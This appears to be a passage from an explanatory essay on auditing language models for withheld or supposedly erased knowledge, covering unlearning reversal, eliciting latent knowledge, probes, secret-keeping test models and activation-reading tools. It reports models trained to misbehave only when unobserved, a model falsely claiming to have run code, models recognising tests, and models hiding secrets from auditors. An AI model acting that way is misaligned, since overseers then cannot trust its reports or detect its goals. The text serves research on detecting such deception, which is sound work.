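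The experiments tested three unlearning methods. One trains the model to make the unwanted text less probable, another pushes the hidden states for such text towards a random direction, and the third trains the model on wrong answers. After retraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model achieved with the same retraining. Recovery often remained high even when the unlearning was strong enough to damage the model's other knowledge.

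Facts that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning were easier to remove. For the invented birth years, two of the three methods kept recovery below 35%. Studies that test unlearning on newly taught facts may therefore overstate how well it removes facts learned in pretraining.

Retraining on unrelated text is an even cleaner test, because the text contains none of the answers. Doshi and Stickland (2024) found in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that this retraining could almost completely restore models' performance after unlearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a case in which as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of what a model was supposed to have lost. In these cases the unlearning had mostly masked the information.

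### Models that never read the text

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to see how a model behaves when the information really is missing. They trained one on the full text and the others on text from which they had removed documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The models trained on filtered text did as well on other subjects as the model trained on the full text.

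The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The filtered models still substantially resisted this training after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards had withstood.

For comparison, the researchers took the model trained on all the documents and applied circuit breaking, which trains a network to scramble the hidden states that unwanted text produces. At first this suppressed the biology answers about as well as filtering did. But when the researchers trained the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions didn't change. The articles restored answers only in the model that had been trained on the relevant documents, so the information must have still been in its weights.

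Filtering doesn't guarantee that every relevant fact is missing, since a filter can overlook documents and a model can infer some facts from others. In one test, O'Brien and colleagues adjusted the filtered models' hidden states to make correct answers more likely. The models then scored higher on multiple-choice questions, but not when they had to rate each answer separately. The researchers suspect that the adjustment taught the models tricks for the multiple-choice format.

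The filtered models could also answer questions about the missing biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Keeping information out of the weights doesn't stop a model from using a copy it finds through a search engine.

### The strongest unlearning results

Filtering requires training a new model, so researchers have kept trying to improve unlearning. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that existing methods tended either to leave the information recoverable or to damage the model too much. Some newer methods do much better on Deeb and Roger's test.

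The best results come from Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They combined their method, MCU, with CIR, which Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang introduced in 2025. The table shows accuracy on three sets of questions, first for the original model and then for models after unlearning and then retraining on related facts. RMU is the method that pushes hidden states towards a random direction.

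| Questions | Original model | RMU | CIR | CIR and MCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 64.0% | 49.8% | 29.7% | 26.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 54.6% | 37.2% | 31.6% |
| Years of events | 68.4% | 64.3% | 39.4% | 30.9% |

With both methods, accuracy after retraining was close to the 25% expected from guessing. The models also kept almost all of their general knowledge, scoring 63.8% to 64.7% on a broad set of exam questions, compared with 65.1% for the original model.

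Xiao and colleagues also offer an explanation of why most unlearning is so easy to reverse. They recorded a model's hidden states on the unwanted text and found that a few directions, shared by many facts, accounted for most of the variation in these states. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes the states along these shared directions, so retraining on some of the facts reverses the change for the others too, often by more than 90%. MCU mainly changes the states along the other directions, which are more specific to individual facts, so retraining on one fact does little to restore another.

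This explanation leaves open whether the facts are gone. Deeb and Roger had warned that their test might fail to detect hidden facts if a method hid each one in a separate part of the model, because lifting the suppression of one fact would not affect the others. A method that works through directions specific to individual facts might do something similar. We would expect these low scores whether the information had been erased or each fact had been suppressed separately.

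Deeb and Roger tried to build a hard case of this kind. They trained a model to hide some people's birth years while still giving other people's, which lowered its accuracy on the hidden ones to 35%. Retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. This result supports the test, but the model had not learned to hide its facts in the way MCU might. Xiao and colleagues say that their evaluation focuses on retraining and that they have not yet tested MCU against jailbreaks or rounding the weights to fewer bits, which can also revive supposedly removed knowledge.

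### What slow relearning shows

Some researchers retrain a model on the facts it was supposed to lose and measure how quickly they return. Recovery within a few steps doesn't by itself show that the facts were still in the model, because a model that never learned them would also learn them from this training. Deeb and Roger point out that we usually don't know how long that would take.

A filtered model of the same design would provide a baseline. Suppose the filtered model needs 2,000 bits of training labels to learn 1,000 answers, but a model that has undergone unlearning needs only 300 bits to reach the same level. The difference of 1,700 bits would be a rough estimate of how much information about the answers the second model's weights still supplied. The estimate would be too high if that model had kept other knowledge that made the answers easier to guess.

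Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use comparisons like this to look for hidden habits rather than facts. They trained models to behave badly only when the instructions said that nobody would review the answers. Under that condition, for example, one model stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten prompting methods failed to distinguish these models from well-behaved ones. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds on open examples of the bad behaviour, letting only 5% of the trainable weights change. The models with the hidden habit picked up the behaviour faster.

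The difference between the two kinds of model depended on how many weights could change. With too few, neither learned anything, and with all of them, both learned the behaviour so easily that the difference disappeared. The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into the model. The output of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes includes false claims to have run code. When only 5% of its weights could change, the model reached 64% of the level that full training produced for this behaviour, but showed no sign of learning to verbally attack users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

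Slow relearning is harder to interpret, because some safeguards are designed to make fine-tuning difficult. Deeb and Roger tested one of these, RepNoise, which adds noise to the hidden states for harmful text. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by retraining the original model. A tester who tried only one or two settings might have concluded that the facts were gone. The small models that Greenblatt and colleagues locked from the start also took longer to unlock, although their abilities were present throughout.

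A useful check would be to teach the model invented facts on the same subject. If it learns these as slowly as the removed facts, the cause may be a general resistance to training. If it learns only the removed facts slowly, something in the weights is probably still suppressing them. If it learns both at the speed of a model that never encountered either, its weights give no detectable help to that training procedure, though they might still help a different one.

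## Finding knowledge a model withholds

Researchers who test unlearning already know which facts to look for, but an auditor who suspects a model is withholding something may not know what it is, and may have no independent way to check an answer.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a diamond in a vault. An AI system guards the diamond using a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show after any sequence of actions. The owner watches the predicted video for each plan and chooses one in which the diamond appears to stay on its pedestal. But in some of these futures, a thief has taken the diamond and left the camera showing a recording of it. The model may need to represent the theft to predict the video correctly. If so, its hidden states contain information about the theft that the owner wants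 but the video doesn't show. This is latent knowledge, which a model has and may use but does not report.

The owner could train a second model, a reporter, to read the hidden states and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would watch thousands of videos and supply the answers for training. Two different kinds of reporter would fit those answers: a "direct translator", which reports what the hidden states represent about the diamond, and a "human simulator", which predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

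When nobody has tampered with the camera, the person's belief is correct and both reporters give the same answer. If both would have predicted such labels with certainty, no number of them provides evidence about which reporter the training has produced. When tampering has fooled the person, the label is wrong and only the simulator matches it. More labels of the same kind therefore either provide no evidence or favour the simulator. People with better sensors would catch some of the tampering, but a simulator could then predict their beliefs instead, and would still be wrong wherever they were fooled.

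Which reporter the owner gets depends on which is easier to learn. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to favour the translator, such as penalizing reporters that need a lot of computation, and described cases where these methods could fail.

Friedman and Duede warned that a probe trained on human labels has the same problem in principle. This hardly matters for facts anyone can look up, such as the venue of Oasis's first gig, but it matters much more if a model has information that nobody can check.

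### Searching for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which avoids any problems with human labels by not using them. The method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

They turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, one answered "Yes" and the other "No", and record the model's hidden state for each. From each "Yes" state they subtract the average of all the "Yes" states, and they do the same for "No", so that a probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe then gives a probability p₊ that the "Yes" text is true and p₋ that the "No" text is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimize the average of

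loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

The first term penalizes pairs of probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to every answer, which would satisfy the first. For the question "Did Oasis first play at the Boardwalk?", probabilities of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 for both gives 0.25.

Swapping the probe's true and false outputs doesn't change the loss, so someone still has to decide which is which. Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test questions. That choice uses at most one bit of label information per test set, far less than thousands of labels would supply.

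Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs, after an adjustment for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The prompt had changed the output without removing the information from the hidden states. Most of the other models weren't misled, so this evidence comes mainly from one model.

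However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any way of sorting questions into two groups can achieve the lowest possible loss, so a probe can be consistent without tracking truth. For example, a probe could give p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 whenever the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse whenever it has an odd number. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero.

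The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so the researchers also ran experiments. They asked Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of them sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In another version, each prompt included the randomly assigned opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict that opinion.

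A subtler experiment had Alice sort texts by topic. In the prompt's examples, she answered correctly except when the text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes gave Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on other topics.

These probes resemble the human simulator. Alice's opinions are as consistent as the truth, so requiring consistency alone can't exclude them. Farquhar and colleagues expect the same problem with more elaborate rules, because representing what each person believes would help a model predict text by many people. They acknowledge that some of their probes may have detected something simpler, such as whether Alice's stated opinion matched the last word of the prompt.

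According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, and the method then picks up the next most prominent one, which need not be truth. In the banana experiment, the method missed the difference between positive and negative reviews, even though plots of the hidden states still showed a weaker separation between them.

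### Easy questions and untrustworthy answers

If some questions are too hard for anyone to label, a probe can still be trained on easier ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether such a probe would still work on the hard questions. They fine-tuned eight models separately on each of twelve kinds of question, making 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned Bob. In Bob's version of addition, for example, a sum counted as right if its first digit was one too high.

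The researchers trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. On Alice's questions, the model's output matched the truth, so a probe could have learned to predict either. In the middle layers, the probes' predictions on Bob's questions mostly matched the truth. The best method reached an AUC of 0.79, which closed about 75% of the gap between a probe trained to predict Bob's answers (0.53) and a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's questions (0.87). In later layers, the probes' predictions sometimes matched Bob's wrong output instead.

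The model also contained the remaining 25%. A probe trained on correct labels for Bob's own questions did almost as well as the probe for Alice's. The shortfall came from transferring a probe from one kind of question to another.

Contrast-consistent search closed 54% of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions, but just 15% when it used all the questions, even though its supposed advantage was that it didn't need labels for the hard ones. Another method learned how probe scores from different layers normally varied on Alice's easy questions, then flagged questions that didn't fit that pattern. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95. These flags don't supply the right answers, but an auditor can use them to identify outputs not to trust.

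This result is encouraging, but the vault is a harder case. Mallen and colleagues tested whether a probe could track the truth when the model's own output differed from it. They didn't test whether a probe could distinguish the truth from the beliefs of a careful person who gets the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. A probe trained on easy questions might learn those beliefs instead.

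### Three kinds of secret-keeping model

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it.

Each Taboo model learned to give hints about one secret word, such as "gold", and never to state it. The word did not appear in the 300 training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints.

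One User Gender model learned to answer as if the user were a woman, and the other as if the user were a man. When asked about dietary iron, for example, one recommended the amount for women who menstruate and the other recommended a lower amount. Both refused to state the user's gender.

The third family of models followed hidden instructions. Each prompt contained an ordinary question and an instruction, such as "reply in Polish", written in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few other symbols. The models learned to obey the instruction without revealing it. Because this secret is in the prompt, finding it is evidence about information a model withholds, but not about facts stored in its weights.

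Before trying to extract the secrets, the researchers checked that the models could use them. For instance, they asked a Taboo model to choose any word and give a hint about it, and the hints usually pointed to its secret word. All three families of models did about as well on such tasks as ordinary models that had the information in their prompts.

The auditor was a smaller language model. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for and gave it a prompt, the reply and the results of one extraction method. It had one guess at the word or the gender, and five at the instruction, which is harder to guess. Another model graded the closest of those five guesses from 0 to 100.

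Black-box methods use only text. One method starts the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and lets the model continue. Another has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. White-box methods use the model's hidden states. The logit lens takes a hidden state from a middle layer and computes which tokens would be most likely if it came from the last layer. A sparse autoencoder breaks a hidden state into many features, each with a short description of what usually activates it. Another white-box method adds random noise to the hidden states.

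The table shows the results when the prompt asked for the secret directly. The word and gender figures are percentages of correct guesses, and the instruction figures are average grades.

| What the auditor received | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| With the start of the reply supplied | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| With the user's next message | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |
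| With logit lens tokens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| With feature descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| With a reply produced under noise | 1.4 | 16.8 | 57.1 |

A random guess at the user's gender would be right half the time. The words "My secret is:" contain no information about the user's gender, so the success of the black-box methods shows that the answer came from the weights. The training seems to have suppressed the secret mainly in the model's normal replies, and the model still revealed it when continuing an unusual text.

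None of the methods worked well on the Taboo models when the prompt asked for the word. Training had strongly suppressed the English word, and results improved when the researchers asked for it in another language. The white-box methods also had the problem that a model can refuse to name the word without first retrieving it, so the hidden states during a refusal may not contain the word even though the weights do.

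When the prompt asked for a hint instead, the auditor guessed the word 42.1% of the time from the hint alone and 84.0% of the time from the hint and the logit lens together. In the direct test, which used the same weights and method with different prompts, the figure was 4.1%.

As a control, Cywiński and colleagues took the same readings from the original models, before they were trained on any secrets. Misleading logit lens tokens from these models lowered the auditor's score on the secret word to 19.4%. On gender, the auditor scored 85.4% on ordinary prompts with feature descriptions from the secret-keeping models and 50.0% with those from the original models. The signal therefore came from the secret training, not from the questions or the auditor's own guesses.

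### Describing hidden states in words

Newer methods use a second language model to interpret the hidden states. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models on about a million examples to answer questions about another model's hidden states. They tested these readers on the same secret-keeping models, which had not been used in the readers' training. A reader named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On hidden instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%.

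A common objection is that such a reader may just reconstruct the prompt's text and guess the secret word from it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this on twelve Taboo models, using prompts that don't contain the word. The reader still produced the word at 14% to 27% of the positions in the text. The word can't have come from the prompt, although it could have come from hints in the model's reply.

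In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. One describes a hidden state in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the state from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to label what the state means.

Anthropic used these descriptions to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and the descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages. The data confirmed what the descriptions had suggested, so the auditors did not have to rely on the descriptions alone in this case.

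Other findings are harder to confirm. The descriptions sometimes indicated that the model was treating a prompt as a test, though its reply didn't mention this. The website Noqta (2026) reports that this happened on about 26% of prompts from a coding benchmark and on fewer than 1% of real conversations. We would expect this pattern if the descriptions were right, but as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, nobody can check them by observing the model's beliefs directly.

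The descriptions also contain many false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that deliberately started the describing model off with false descriptions. After training, the pair accounted for 68% of the variation in the hidden states, compared with 70% for a normal pair, yet 99.3% of its statements about the text were wrong. The false descriptions may have worked this well because they still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word alone is enough to rebuild much of the hidden state. Even the normal pair's statements were mostly wrong, though Anthropic's larger version was more accurate, especially about general themes.

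Contrast-consistent search has the same weakness because very different readouts can satisfy the training objective, and only some of them are true. Auditors therefore need to test each claim separately. In one such test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recorded a description of Claude planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited it to refer to a mouse, converted the edit into a change to the hidden state, and found that the model's rhyme changed about half the time. This is evidence that the description captured something the model was using.

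### How far planted secrets resemble ordinary knowledge

When researchers plant a secret in a model, they can check whether a method recovers it correctly, but the way they plant it may make it easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models' hidden states before and after fine-tuning on a single narrow subject, using only the first few tokens of random web pages. The differences often revealed the subject, even though the pages had nothing to do with it. For example, the hidden states of a model trained on cake recipes may contain traces of baking whatever text it processes.

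That study included several Taboo models. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the traces. Cywiński and colleagues found the same problem in an early draft, where white-box methods were unrealistically successful on the Taboo models. They retrained the Taboo and User Gender models with ten times as much ordinary conversation as secret material, and the figures in the table come from the retrained models.

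A more realistic test uses models that developers trained to withhold facts for their own reasons. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models that often refuse to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or make false statements about them. For the main test, they chose 90 questions that one of the censored models tended to answer inaccurately, from 960 that a language model had generated. They collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model and counted how many each method extracted.

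Supplying the start of the reply helped both here and on planted secrets, as did leaving out the usual conversation format and having the model continue a plain text. Having the model write the user's next message was the best method on planted secrets, but here it made the answers less accurate than simply asking. Sparse autoencoders, which had done well on the user's gender, revealed little here that wasn't already in the prompt.

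Fine-tuning had the largest effect on one model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. In ten replies to each question, the original model mentioned 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty about other subjects, it mentioned 73%. The examples contained none of the facts, so the model must have already learned the ones it mentioned. The facts came from a different model, so Qwen may have left out some of the other 27% because it never learned them.

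The censored models could also judge their own answers. When the researchers presented an answer as if another model had written it, the censored model recognized false statements nearly as well as an uncensored model did. The information was available for judging answers but not for giving them, which is the kind of difference Elga and Rayo's access table describes.

These models are still an imperfect substitute for the vault. Their developers trained them to censor particular subjects, and the suppression was incomplete, since the researchers preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for information that nobody had deliberately planted or suppressed. They gave Qwen3-8B samples of writing and asked for the author's age group, the period of the book or the author's native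 language. All three help predict the next word, but developers probably don't train models to report them.

The researchers asked in 32 different ways, and in almost every case the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own hidden states than from the text itself. This suggests that ordinary training can also produce information that a model uses but can't readily report. However, the model that wrote the descriptions is also a language model and may have worked out some of the answers itself. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.8, was much better at answering directly from the text, so information that is latent in one model may be easy for another to report.

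### When an audit finds nothing

A failed search is stronger evidence that a model has no secret when the method usually detects secrets that exist. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain kind of secret, and uses a method that never raises a false alarm. If the method detects such secrets 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If it detects them 7% of the time, as the best method did for the Taboo word, the chance falls only to about 19%.

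Auditing for hidden motives is still closer to the second case. According to Noqta, auditing agents that used Anthropic's descriptions identified the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without them. That is an improvement, but one failed search with such a tool would be weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive.

The detection rate also has to come from tests on the same kind of secret. An auditor who expected the 97.7% rate for the user's gender to hold for a censored model would have badly overestimated what the same method could find. In the secret-keeping experiments, the auditor knew whether it was looking for a word, an instruction or a gender. Someone auditing a new model usually doesn't know this, so their detection rate is probably lower.

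Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why a description might leave something out. First, the hidden states may not contain the information. This may be true of an author's age, which was hard to infer even for Claude Opus 4.8. Second, the information may be present but contribute so little to rebuilding the hidden state that descriptions lose it as the describing model is trained for longer. That may be why descriptions became less informative about a book's period as training continued. Third, the describing model may not yet have learned to report the information. Descriptions revealed the Taboo word increasingly often through most of the describing model's training, so an early test would have missed secrets that a later one found.

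A reader can also have blind spots. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that training a reader on the hidden states of secret-keeping models could make it worse at reporting particular concepts. Readers trained on similar data may miss the same concepts, so using several of them helps less than it seems.

An auditor can test their methods by planting secrets of the suspected kind in copies of the model, mixing in plenty of ordinary training text, and measuring how often the methods find them. If the methods find none of the planted secrets, their failure to find any in the original model is almost no evidence that it has none. If they find most of them, the same failure is good evidence against similar secrets, but much weaker evidence against information the model acquired in some other way. The prompts also need to vary, because when a model refuses to answer, its hidden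 states may not contain the secret at all.
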